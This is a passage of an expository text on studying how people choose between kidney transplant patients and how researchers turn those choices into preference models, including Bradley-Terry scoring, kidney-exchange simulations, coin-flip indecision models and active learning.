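The kidney participants usually had reasons to give, but fluent reasons can be misleading. In a 2012 experiment on choice blindness, the psychologists Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had people fill in a paper survey of moral opinions, then used a conjuring trick to reverse the meaning of two statements they had already rated. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had meant a few minutes earlier. Some may have just trusted the page. Even so, the experiment shows that a good argument doesn't prove the speaker held the view before being asked to defend it. This matters for the kidney interviews because, before the opening comparison, the interviewer tells participants which two features they have called important. If the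 interviewer had misunderstood, some participants might have gone along with the mistake and found reasons for it.

### Ratings against reasons

The interviews produced some evidence about the interview method itself. Most participants gave their highest ratings to the last two strategies, if-then statements and weights, and many chose weights as the best description of what they had done. When the interviewer asked what the weights were, these participants could say that one feature mattered more than another but not by how much. Participants also often confused describing how they had decided with recommending how a hospital should decide. The committee scenario invites this confusion because it required them to do both from the start.

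Keswani and colleagues concluded that the ratings were not very useful and that the reasons people gave during the comparisons revealed more. Earlier research also found weaknesses in reports given afterwards. When students reported their thoughts immediately after solving a problem, Russo and colleagues found substantial forgetting or invention on every task. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that reports during a decision generally gave more insight into its steps than reports afterwards. The kidney ratings came even later than the students' reports, covered several decisions at once, and used phrases that the researchers had written.

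The interviews revealed more in the sense that the stated reasons were richer, and the researchers could build a picture of someone's thinking from them. But they did not test whether that picture was correct. That would have required predicting further choices from it, and each participant made only three. The researchers also say that the interviews can't detect considerations people used but didn't mention.

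### Rules for a sound protocol

Most of these weaknesses have cheap remedies, and anyone planning similar interviews could build them in from the start.

1. Practise on something harmless. Mental multiplication works, and a choice between two flats to rent would be closer to the real task. Go on until the participant has stopped explaining things to the interviewer.
2. Say little while the person is deciding. When their students fell silent for more than a few seconds, Russo and colleagues said, "Please tell me what you are thinking." They needed to do this only about once in fifty trials. Keep "why?" until the participant has chosen.
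3. Ask about the case that the participant has just decided before asking about general habits. Then ask, as a separate question, whether a hospital should adopt the same approach as a rule.
4. Put open questions before lists, as Keswani and colleagues did, and keep a record of which features people volunteered. Swap the order of the patients for half the participants.
5. Test reasons by changing the case. If someone gives an obese patient lower priority because of surgical risk, ask what they would do if the risk were the same for both patients. A changed answer suggests that the reason was doing some work. If the answer stays the same, the participant may have another reason or may just dislike obesity, and it is worth asking which.
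6. Have participants restate their views in their own words before building a question on them. After the choice-blindness experiments, a nod is not enough.
7. Vary whatever might distort the answers. Some participants could hear about the AI only at the end, if an ethics board agrees and they can then withdraw their answers. A silent group should judge the same pairs.
8. Collect enough choices to check the story against. Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, have developed a way to do this for everyday decisions such as which home to rent. People make their choices and then report how they think they made them, and the researchers compare each report with the process that a computer model infers from the choices. Kidney researchers could do the same by adding a survey of several dozen pairs to a short interview.
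9. Before publishing a count, write down what qualifies as an instance and have someone who does not know the hypothesis code a share of the transcripts. Van den Broek notes that a coding scheme, once adopted, largely determines which phenomena a study can pick up. If the only codes are "weights" and "cutoffs", a participant who chose out of pity will end up under one of them.

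## What reasons do people give when they choose between two patients?

Almost all of the twenty Americans whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought age should count in deciding who gets a kidney, and most thought the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not. They were more divided about the other features. People who agreed that a feature mattered often had different reasons, which could lead them to disagree in another case.

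### One feature, several reasons

Participants gave these main arguments for and against each feature:

| Feature | Why some would count it | Why others would not, or only with care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Younger patients have more life ahead and fewer complications | Older people deserve treatment too |
| Years of life gained | The same kidney does more good | The forecast may be wrong, for instance if the patient dies in an accident |
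| Dependents | The transplant helps more people and may keep children out of foster care | It is unfair to people without children |
| Years on the waiting list | Urgency, suffering, or fairness in a queue | Another patient may be closer to death |
| Drinking and smoking | They may harm the new kidney, or may have caused the illness | They are in the past, or the patient has had treatment |
| Serious crimes | The patient has behaved badly | They have no medical relevance, and the justice system is biased |
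| Obesity | It makes surgery riskier, or the patient is responsible for it | Genes, illness or poverty may be the cause |
| Work hours after the transplant | They indicate quality of life or a contribution to society | A kidney should not depend on productivity |

Most participants wanted to count waiting time, but for different reasons. Five took a long wait as a sign of urgent need. Six were thinking of the years a patient had spent ill or on dialysis, and four thought it only fair that whoever had waited longest should go first. Some gave more than one reason.

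The last two reasons would be hard to tell apart if every patient joined the waiting list on the day they started dialysis. Anna and Ben, the invented patients from earlier, show the difference, because Ben has been on dialysis longer and Anna has been on the list longer. Someone who wants to respect the queue should choose Anna, and someone who wants to make up for suffering should choose Ben. Someone concerned with urgency needs to know which of them is likely to die first, and could ignore the list if doctors could predict that well. In a survey that shows only "years on the waiting list", all three people might appear to give those years the same weight, so a hospital that applied this weight to Ben would have to guess which reason they had in mind.

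Twelve participants thought dependents were relevant. One wanted to put "a little bit higher value on the life that is supporting other lives". Another participant objected that having dependents doesn't mean a patient will take care of the kidney. The twelve also disagreed about how to count dependents. Three cared only whether a patient had any, and two cared mainly about young ones.

How often people mention a factor is a poor guide to how much it matters to them. In *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation*, a study of British kidney patients, having children or other dependents was among the lowest-rated factors, yet it came up repeatedly in the interviews. People may have more to say about a factor when they feel torn about it.

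Some participants felt torn about obesity because they accepted that it could affect the operation but thought it unfair to penalise patients for something outside their control. Three participants suggested giving little or no weight to features that raised such worries, or using them only to break ties. A person who does this may have strong views about a feature that rarely changes their choice.

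### Looking forward and looking back

Participants made two kinds of argument about drinking and smoking. One participant wanted patients to have such habits under some control before they received a kidney. In this argument, past behaviour matters as evidence of how well the transplant will turn out. Another participant said that past behaviour should "absolutely matter" if the patient had been warned. Here it matters because the patient is responsible for what has already happened.

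The forward-looking argument fits easily into consequentialism, the view that the right choice is the one with the best results. Blame for past conduct fits less easily, because giving the kidney to somebody else can't undo the drinking. A consequentialist could still support a rule that gave heavy drinkers lower priority if it discouraged other people from drinking, but the reason would be deterrence rather than what this patient deserves.

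Arguments about blame and about likely outcome usually favour the same patient, so a choice alone doesn't reveal which one a person had in mind. Researchers can separate them by describing a patient who is to blame for the illness but will do well. *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility* compares such a patient with one who has a genetic condition. The first patient could be held responsible for his or her cirrhosis, a serious liver disease, but will stay sober and so has a good outlook.

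Three members of the kidney interview team and a colleague used a similar approach in two online experiments published in 2024. In the first, 188 people read about patients who had drunk heavily, taken drugs, smoked or eaten badly, and who didn't get a kidney because it went to someone without that history. Participants held patients who had given up the habit after their diagnosis less responsible for not getting the kidney, by 0.79 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of patients' responsibility for the habit and for the disease changed much less, which makes sense because stopping after a diagnosis can't change what caused the disease.

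In the second experiment, 445 people decided which of two patients should get the kidney. One patient had given up an unhealthy habit, and a doctor thought relapse unlikely. Both patients had the same prospects, so expected outcomes gave no reason to prefer either. Even so, about 70 per cent of participants gave the kidney to the patient who had never had the habit when the other had known, or could easily have found out, that it could damage the kidneys. This fell to 62 per cent when the other patient had no easy way of knowing. Nearly everyone else chose to decide at random.

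The fall suggests that people consider what a patient could have known. Some of the remaining 62 per cent may have blamed patients even for harm they could not foresee, while others may have doubted that a former heavy drinker would really do as well. The two patients were otherwise alike, so the experiment can't show whether people would still count past behaviour against a patient who stood to gain ten more years of life than the other.

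People may also cite blame because they expect a patient who is at fault to benefit less. In the focus groups reported in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, some members of the public wanted to use "own fault" as a stand-in for how much a patient would benefit. If they learned that a particular patient would benefit as much as anyone else, they would have no reason to count that patient's fault.

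Forward-looking arguments raise their own fairness problem, because they can penalise patients for something they have not yet done. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) accept that it is hard to hold patients responsible for future conduct that they have had no chance to control, but still defend using predictions of it, because livers are scarce and better outcomes save more lives. In their survey of 172 British adults, most would give priority to patients predicted to drink less (76.5 per cent) or to take their medication more reliably (78.6 per cent), but only 24.7 per cent would do so for lower predicted criminality. Participants seem to have accepted behavioural predictions mainly when the behaviour affected the transplant.

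Participants cared about more than results, however. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues told half of them that one patient's immune system made rejection of the liver twice as likely, and the other half that the patient's failure to take medication would have the same effect. In both versions the prediction was right 90 per cent of the time. In the immune-system version, 91.9 per cent supported giving this patient lower priority, compared with 69.8 per cent in the medication version, even though the expected outcome was the same. Participants may have thought it unfair to judge people on future behaviour, or they may have doubted that anyone could predict it so accurately.

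### Ten years and a dependent, or twenty years

The third comparison in the kidney interviews shows how people can reach an answer when the features conflict. The pair came from an earlier survey by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, which gave these values:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
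| Dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

The interview version also listed past serious crimes. Twelve of the twenty participants chose A. In the survey, where people saw the pair repeatedly, 52.9 per cent of the answers favoured A.

Eight participants said they based a decision on a single prominent feature. One, who found the choice very difficult, chose B based on years of life. Another felt that the positives and negatives cancelled out and chose A because of the longer wait. Psychologists would call this a heuristic, a shortcut that leaves out part of the information, though several of these participants had first ruled out other features as irrelevant or too similar between the patients to matter.

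Other participants used cutoffs. A has the advantage if all that matters about dependents is whether a patient has any, or if waiting time becomes a concern at five years. For years gained, the choice depends on the cutoff. Someone who thought that a transplant should provide at least fifteen years would choose B. One participant chose A partly because ten more years could mean leaving behind a young adult instead of a child. On that view, A's ten years make a great difference, and B's extra decade matters less. The participant was still unhappy with the choice: "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

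A third method is to count advantages, which psychologists call tallying. Patient A is ahead on dependents and waiting time, and patient B on years gained, so A wins by two to one. If work hours also count, B is ahead on those too, and the patients tie. Body weight could then break the tie, but only for someone who has decided whether being underweight or being obese is worse. Four participants assigned points to the patients in some form. One of them reached a tie on this pair and chose by the feature that mattered most to them. On the second pair, the same participant counted three advantages against two, then added that dependents and years of life should count for more, which is close to a system of weights.

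In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, the same group of researchers (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) later wrote out several such rules as exact procedures for simulated decision-makers. In one procedure, the decision-maker takes the logarithm of the years gained and rounds it down. The logarithm makes each extra year add less than the one before. If the two patients tie, the kidney goes to the one with more dependents, and if they still tie, to the one who has waited longer.

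With natural logarithms, A's ten years become 2.30 and B's twenty become 2.996. Both round down to 2, so A wins because of the dependent. If B gained 21 years instead, the result would be 3.04, which rounds down to 3, and B would win. The rule is supposed to express the reasonable idea that additional years matter less and less, but the rounding makes a single year decisive, which few people who say they care less about later years would intend.

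The 12–8 vote therefore gives little evidence of why people preferred A. If both patients had waited three years, participants who chose A for the longer wait would no longer have that reason, but those who chose A because of the dependent could still choose A.

### Differences that people ignore

Nearly all participants ignored at least one feature of the patients. Most ignored work hours in both fixed pairs, although the patients' hours differed considerably. Seven also ignored features they cared about because the difference seemed too small. In the second pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 and had waited seven. One participant dismissed the two-year difference in waiting time and chose A for the extra years of life. Waiting times in the third pair also differed by two years, but another participant based the whole decision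 on that difference. Whether people consider two years a small difference depends on the person and on the patients' other features.

A choice between two patients can seem easy to someone who has already ruled out the features that make it hard. One participant, who had refused to consider work hours or waiting time, quickly chose A in the second pair because A had more dependents, more years to gain and a healthier weight. The two excluded features were the ones that favoured B. Many people in the earlier survey had found the same pair difficult.

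Some features mattered only in combination with others. Two participants said that child dependents should count only when the children were young, or when the patient was young, which they took as a sign that the children were too. For these participants, the value of a dependent changes with the patient's age, so no single number can express it. Another participant would generally favour a patient who had waited a long time, but not over a new patient with only a year to live.

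People may also be mistaken about why they changed the weight of a feature. One participant gave waiting time more weight in the third pair of patients than in the second, and explained that the patients in the third pair were closer in dependents and in expected years of life. But in the survey, the difference in dependents was one in both pairs, and the difference in years gained rose from five in the second pair to ten in the third. The participant may have misremembered the second pair or had some other reason for the change. A researcher who accepted the explanation would record a rule that doesn't fit the cases it came from.

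Keswani and colleagues counted ten participants as using cutoffs or otherwise transforming a feature. These participants reasoned non-linearly, meaning that equal differences in a feature didn't count equally. One participant treated one dependent and two the same because the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent.

Twenty interviews can show that some people reason like this, but not how many do. They may have made shortcuts look more common than they are, because the pairs were hard and people had to justify their choices aloud. They could also have missed some shortcuts. For example, the two fixed pairs could not reveal whether someone stops counting dependents after the second, because no patient in them had more than two.

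People's stated reasons can be checked against a long series of their choices. Cousins and colleagues fitted a flexible model to the answers of one participant in the earlier survey. It suggested that the first dependent mattered much more to this person than the second, and that years of life gained mattered only when a patient had no dependents. Both patterns resemble what people described in the interviews. But the flexible model correctly predicted 78 per cent of this person's other choices, and an ordinary weighted model predicted 76 per cent. The difference is too small to prove that the person was using a cutoff.

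### Changes of mind and missing information

Of the four participants who changed their minds during the interview, two reversed their opinion on dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that work hours should not matter, but began to consider them in the second pair as a sign of how good life after the transplant would be. This participant already cared about quality of life and had noticed that work hours could indicate it, but had not come to value productivity itself. A model trained on the earlier answer would leave out work hours, and one trained on the later answer might reward patients for working, so neither would capture what the participant meant.

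Six participants expressed uncertainty about their judgements. One tried to assign points to the patients but got stuck when they scored the same. Four said they needed more information and that it might change their decision. In two other interviews, the researchers could not identify a clear strategy, or the strategy seemed to change from one pair of patients to the next. They acknowledge that they may not have asked enough questions.

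People who struggle to choose between two patients may be unsure about values or about facts. Someone who can't decide whether having a dependent outweighs ten years of life may need time to think, or may regard the patients as equally deserving. Someone who asks how old the dependent is needs a fact that the researcher could supply. If both people are forced to choose, the data won't show which kind of uncertainty each one had.

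When a fact is missing, people may fill it in. The participant who said that ten years could be the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult had to imagine the child, because the interview mentioned only a "dependent". In the survey that the pair came from, the dependents were elderly. If this participant had pictured an 85-year-old father, the argument about a child growing up would not have applied, and the participant might have lost the reason for choosing A. The same person could picture a child one week and a parent the next, and give opposite answers without any change in moral views.

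## How are people's choices turned into a model?

The people Keswani and colleagues interviewed could say that one feature mattered more than another, but not by how much. Researchers can estimate this from people's choices. If someone gives the kidney to a patient with one dependent over a patient who would gain five more years of life, but not over one who would gain fifteen more, then that person values a dependent at between five and fifteen years of life. With enough choices, a computer can narrow the range for several features at once.

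### Weights and probabilities

Most researchers in this field start with a linear model, which gives each patient a score:

S(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

S(A) is patient A's score. The values a₁, a₂ and a₃ describe A on three features, for example 10 years of life gained, 1 dependent and 5 years on the waiting list. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the points that each extra year or dependent adds. Patient B's score, S(B), uses the same weights. Each additional feature adds a term to both scores. Researchers often call the score a utility, but using it doesn't commit anyone to utilitarianism. For example, if a person would hold past crimes against a patient, that person's model has a negative weight on crimes.

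People don't always pick the patient with the higher score, especially when the scores are close. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this by turning the gap between the scores into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(S(B) − S(A)))

P(A) is the chance that the person chooses A. The constant e, roughly 2.718, is raised to the power of B's score minus A's. If the scores are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50 per cent. If A leads by one point, it is 73 per cent, and if A leads by three, it is 95 per cent.

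The example below uses the pair of patients that divided the interview participants. Its weights are invented, and it leaves out work hours and body weight, which is the same as giving each a weight of zero.

| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained | 0.08 | 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 | 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 |
| Dependents | 0.6 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0 × 0.6 = 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 0.1 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
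| Score | | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The scores tie, so the predicted chance of choosing A is 50 per cent. If the weight on dependents rises from 0.6 to 0.8, A's score becomes 2.1, A leads by 0.2, and the chance of choosing A rises to about 55 per cent.

The ratio of two weights works like an exchange rate. At 0.6 points, a dependent is worth as much as 7.5 years of life (0.6 divided by 0.08), and at 0.8 points, ten years. The overall size of the weights reflects how consistently a person chooses, with larger weights meaning less wavering. If all the weights in the second version doubled, every exchange rate would stay the same, but A's lead would grow to 0.4 and the chance of choosing A to 60 per cent. Comparing two people's raw weights is therefore misleading, and Boerstler and colleagues rescaled each participant's weights to the same overall length before using them.

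To fit the model, a computer starts with initial weights and works out how likely each of the person's answers would be if those weights were right. It multiplies these probabilities together, then adjusts the weights until the product is as large as possible. Statisticians call this procedure logistic regression when they use it with this formula. Researchers then test the model on answers they held back, because a model can match the answers used to fit it and still predict new ones poorly.

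In a model of one person, a predicted 50 per cent chance of choosing A over B means that the person could choose either. In a model fitted to many people, the same prediction may mean that half of them are sure of A and the other half are sure of B.

### A demonstration on kidney exchange

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) made the earliest full attempt to take such choices from a questionnaire into allocation software, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. They collected their data in 2016 and 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay.

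Freedman and colleagues began by asking 100 people to name four features of a patient that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account, and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and discarded those that the US system already used, such as medical compatibility. Age received the most mentions, with 80 in favour and 10 against, followed by health problems that people generally see as within a patient's control, such as those due to diet or drug use (53 to 5), and other health problems unrelated to the kidneys (44 to 9). Dependents had 18 mentions in favour and 5 against, and criminal record had 9 and 4. The researchers kept the top three categories. They admit that people probably mentioned age so often partly because the instructions had used it as an example.

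This is an unreliable way to choose features, because people may not mention something they would consider relevant if asked. According to the paper, the team set dependents aside because few people brought them up. The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?*, a press report on the project, says instead that there was too much dissent about them, but supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one in the published counts. In the later interviews, everyone was asked about dependents, and most thought they were relevant.

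For the second survey, the researchers reduced each feature to two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people, each paid a dollar, judged all 28 pairs in random order, producing 8,092 choices. Half of the participants saw each pair with the patients in reverse order, so any habit of picking the patient at the top would cancel out.

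| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Bradley-Terry score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, skin cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, skin cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, skin cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
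| 70, drank heavily, skin cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the same Bradley-Terry model in a different notation. Each patient has a positive score p = e^S, and the chance of choosing the first patient over the second is p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). For the top two rows, this chance is 1 / (1 + 0.236), or 81 per cent.

Freedman and colleagues warn against concluding that people considered the first patient's life four times as important as the second's. The gap is large because hardly anyone preferred the second patient. A small advantage that everybody notices produces a higher score than a large one that people dispute. The answers may also have been hasty. Participants took seven minutes on average, or about fifteen seconds per pair, and the fastest finished in a minute and a half.

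The researchers also fitted a linear version, which gives each of the three features a weight instead of giving each patient a separate score. The paper's table seems to list the resulting patient scores in the wrong order, because the printed scores don't combine as a linear model requires. When reordered to fit a linear model, they rank the eight patients exactly as the separate scores do, so the model loses little by adding up three weights.

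### What the scores did to the patients

Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties between equally large sets of swaps. Suppose one pair in the exchange has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs have the reverse. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both, so one patient with type B must keep waiting. Ordinary software picks between the two type B patients arbitrarily.

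The adapted program first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, regardless of who they are. Among the solutions that reach this number, it then picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. It therefore never gives up a transplant to favour a preferred patient. The researchers imposed this limit because they had only asked survey participants to choose between one patient and another, not between groups such as two young patients and three old ones.

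The researchers tested the program in a simulated exchange modelled on the US one. Pairs of patients and donors arrived and left each day, and half of the proposed transplants fell through, as often happens in practice. Over twenty runs of five simulated years, the ordinary and the adapted programs each matched about 62 per cent of the pairs. The ordinary program matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate, while the adapted one matched the most favoured patients nearly twice as often as the least favoured.

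Almost all of this effect fell on pairs who were already hard to match, because the patient had blood type O and could accept only a type O kidney, or because the donor had type AB and could give only to a type AB patient. For everyone else, the two programs gave similar results. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type therefore lost very little, while one with type O lost a good deal. No one had asked the survey participants whether age and drinking should matter most for patients whose blood types made them hardest to match. This pattern resulted from how the exchange works and became apparent only in simulation.

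When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed. The replacement could still change which group of patients is favored. With the original scores, one patient from the top row and one from the bottom row total 1.003, more than the 0.472 for two patients from the second row. With the nearly equal numbers, the two second-row patients have the higher total, 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases must have been rare. But the test changed only the gaps between eight fixed ranks. If patients could have any age and any drinking habit, changing the weight on age would alter the ranking.

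Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They say that would require more than two values for age, expert advice on matters such as the outlook after skin cancer, and the involvement of patients, donors and surgeons. Schaich Borg told The Outline that the team was not arguing for AI to replace human decision-making. But committees already set the priorities in most exchanges, using methods that Freedman and colleagues describe as often opaque and ad hoc. A flawed survey whose workings are public may compare quite well with the committees' methods.

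### When people would rather not choose

Everyone in that survey had to pick a patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They asked two groups fifteen questions about who should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also say that they would flip a coin.

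The second group chose to flip a coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30 per cent. A researcher might discard these answers, or might split each one evenly between the two patients, on the theory that people flip a coin when they see no reason to prefer either one. Neither method reproduces the result from the group that had to choose, where the more popular patient got 83 per cent of the votes. In the second group, the figure is 89 per cent if the coin flips are discarded and 77 per cent if they are split.

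McElfresh and colleagues describe two nearly identical patients, one who has three drinks a week and one who has four. They report that people who must choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but that most prefer to flip a coin if they can. A model trained on forced choices would learn that a difference of one drink a week decides who gets the kidney, when most people apparently think it shouldn't.

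People may decline to choose because the two patients seem equally deserving, because both have such strong claims that rejecting either feels wrong, or because each is better in a different way. McElfresh and colleagues turned these and similar ideas into five models. Each model scores the coin as well as the patients, and the option with the highest score is the most likely answer. In the simplest model, the coin has a fixed score, which is compared with the difference between the patients' scores. For the tied pair above, with an invented score of 1 for the coin, this model predicts a coin flip 58 per cent of the time and each patient 21 per cent of the time. The ordinary model can only predict 50–50, whether the person is torn or indifferent.

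The researchers then fitted the models to each participant separately. Each person judged 40 pairs of patients, 20 for fitting and 20 for testing. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the simple gap model gave the best predictions for 29, and a model in which people decline to choose when both patients have high scores did so for 22. The standard model was best for only 5. A small neural network was best for 30 people but did very badly for many others, because it had more or less memorised the 20 answers it was trained on. One model that fitted some people well seems implausible, because it assumes that people flip a coin when one patient is clearly better. With only 20 answers to test each person's models, which one came out best may depend heavily on chance.

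Why people flip a coin matters for policy, though. Those who do it because they think two patients have equal claims want a lottery, but those who do it to avoid responsibility for a death might be glad to let a doctor or a rule decide. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) later gave language models scenarios from both this research and the eight-patient survey.

### Choosing the next question

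A survey can cover only a tiny part of the possible cases. The five features in Boerstler and colleagues' second study allow 5.76 million comparisons, and participants saw at most 600. Many randomly chosen questions are also wasted because one patient is ahead on every feature that matters, which makes the answer obvious.

Active learning means choosing each question based on the earlier answers. If someone has ranked one dependent above five years of life but below fifteen, the program might next ask about ten, and then about seven or twelve, depending on the reply. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated people to test when this works. It compares random questions with two active methods. One asks about the pair that is closest to a tie under its current model. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps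 track of many possible sets of weights and asks the question whose answer would narrow them down most.

When the simulated people had fixed weights and answered reliably, both active methods learned faster than random questions. The results were less happy when people behaved more like the ones in the interviews:

- Some simulated people changed their weights partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method often overtook random questions again within ten or twenty further questions. With ten features and a change after question 20 or 30, both active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they had built their questions on answers that no longer applied.
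- Others used if-then rules, let one feature alter the importance of another, or relied on information missing from the survey, while the program assumed a linear model. The further they departed from that model, the smaller the advantage of active learning, and with few features and if-then rules it could do worse than random questions.
- Where people had steady weights but made slips on close calls, the Bayesian method kept its lead. Where the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, active learning gave almost no benefit.

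Real people probably do several of these things at once, which the simulations didn't test. Active learning also presents people with more close calls, where they are most likely to contradict themselves. Keswani and colleagues suggest some repairs, such as giving recent answers more weight or including interactions between features in the model, but most of these require researchers to know in advance what will go wrong. They also cite earlier work showing that data collected through active learning are tied to the model used to select the questions. A researcher who later suspects that people use cutoffs may find that the data include no questions about three dependents, because under the linear model used to select them, those questions would have added no information.

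A cautious survey designer would therefore mix the two kinds of question. The random ones can reveal a change of mind or a wrong assumption, and they provide a fair test of the finished model.

### Editing first, then comparing

The cutoffs that people described in the interviews don't fit a linear model, in which every dependent adds the same number of points. For example, a person might give a patient 0.8 points for the first dependent and nothing for any others. A linear model fitted to this person's choices among patients with up to two dependents would add around 0.4 points per dependent, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

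Cousins and colleagues proposed a two-stage model. In the first stage, an editing rule transforms each feature of a patient. It might turn the number of dependents into "none" or "some", shrink the value of later years of life, or set work hours to zero. In the second stage, a fixed rule such as Bradley-Terry combines the edited features and compares the patients. The computer learns a separate set of editing rules for each person. It can also learn that one feature changes the treatment of another, for instance that years of life count only when a patient has no dependents.

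They derived this structure from five axioms, or basic assumptions about how a person's choices hang together:

1. The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
2. If you know how likely the person is to choose A over B, and B over C, you can work out how likely they are to choose A over C.
3. For any patient and any probability, there is some other patient who would produce exactly that probability. This is a technical condition, which rules out gaps.
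4. If you know the effect of changing one feature and the effect of changing another, you can work out the effect of changing both.
5. The fourth axiom may fail for a few named features that alter how the others count. Otherwise it holds. This is a looser alternative to the fourth axiom.

The first three together imply that a choice depends only on the gap between two scores, as in Bradley-Terry. Adding the fourth makes each score a sum of separately edited features, and replacing the fourth with the fifth allows the exceptions. The ordinary linear model is the special case of the two-stage model in which every editing rule just multiplies a feature by a weight.

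Cousins and colleagues regard the first three axioms as reasonable ideals and don't claim that the last two hold for everyone. Philosophers have doubted even the general idea behind the fourth. In 1988 Shelly Kagan argued that adding up the contributions of an act's features doesn't always settle its moral status, because one feature's contribution may depend on the others. Cousins and colleagues also acknowledge that people sometimes break the first two axioms, so it is unclear whether their model describes how people decide or how they would like to decide.

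The researchers used five simulated decision-makers to test whether the model could recover a known procedure. The first, DM1, gives one point to the patient who would gain more years of life, one to each patient with any dependents, and one to each patient who has waited more than six years. It then adds a random amount to the difference between the totals, so it sometimes picks the patient with fewer points.

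In the pair from the interviews, A gets a point for the dependent and B gets one for the extra years. DM1 is therefore split 50–50, exactly like the linear model with the first set of invented weights. But small changes to the patients drive the two apart:

| Change to the pair | Chance of choosing A, linear model | Chance of choosing A, DM1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A has waited 7 years instead of 5 | 55% | 84% |
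| A has 3 dependents instead of 1 | 77% | 50% |
| B gains 11 years of life instead of 20 | 67% | 50% |

The two-stage model recovered two jumps from 1,000 of DM1's choices, one at the first dependent and one after six years of waiting. A linear model can't show either. The two-stage model also correctly predicted 76 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back, compared with 74 per cent for the linear model and 68 per cent for a decision tree, a model made of if-then questions.

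DM1, as described, breaks the second axiom. Suppose three patients differ only in years of life gained, with 25, 10 and 5 years. DM1 prefers the first to the second by one point, the second to the third by one point, and the first to the third also by one point. Now suppose instead that DM1 prefers the first to the second because the first has a dependent, and the second to the third because the second has waited longer. Each preference is still worth one point, but DM1 now prefers the first to the third by two points. The probabilities of choosing the first over the second and the second over the third are the same in both cases, but the probability of choosing the first over the third differs. The two-stage model can only approximate a person who decides this way, and some people in the interviews did much the same by simply counting advantages.

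### How little the choices reveal

Cousins and colleagues also tried the model on real people, using data from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies. They fitted a separate model to 70 per cent of each person's answers and used it to predict the rest, repeating this twenty times with different splits. The table gives the average share of choices that each kind of model predicted correctly.

| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated people (5) |
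| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Linear (logistic regression) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Single decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For real people, the two-stage model was one percentage point more accurate in one study and no more accurate in the other. Accuracy for individuals varied by five or six points around the averages. Details of method can matter more than the choice between the top two models. Boerstler and colleagues reported 91 and 89 per cent accuracy for random forests in the same two studies, several points higher than in the table, though they included more participants and may have prepared the data differently.

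The linear model was only four points behind even with the simulated people, whose rules the researchers had written. One reason is that most random pairs are easy. If A has more dependents, a longer wait and more years to gain, people who use weights, cutoffs or a count of advantages will all choose A. These methods lead to different choices only in a minority of pairs, and in those pairs people's inconsistency makes it harder to tell which method they are using.

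A model can predict nine out of ten of a person's choices and still misrepresent how that person decides. Predictive accuracy therefore doesn't show that people add up weights, as linear models assume, or that they edit features first, as the slightly more accurate two-stage model assumes. The editing rules found with the two-stage model may be real habits, or just one of several descriptions that fit the choices equally well.

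Researchers could learn more by choosing pairs for which the models' predictions differ. In the third row of the DM1 table, where A has three dependents, one model predicts 77 per cent and the other 50 per cent. About two dozen answers to questions like this would usually be enough to tell which model is closer. The same approach would work for the weights in Zilberstein and colleagues' heart-transplant study.

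### Must a model reason as people do?

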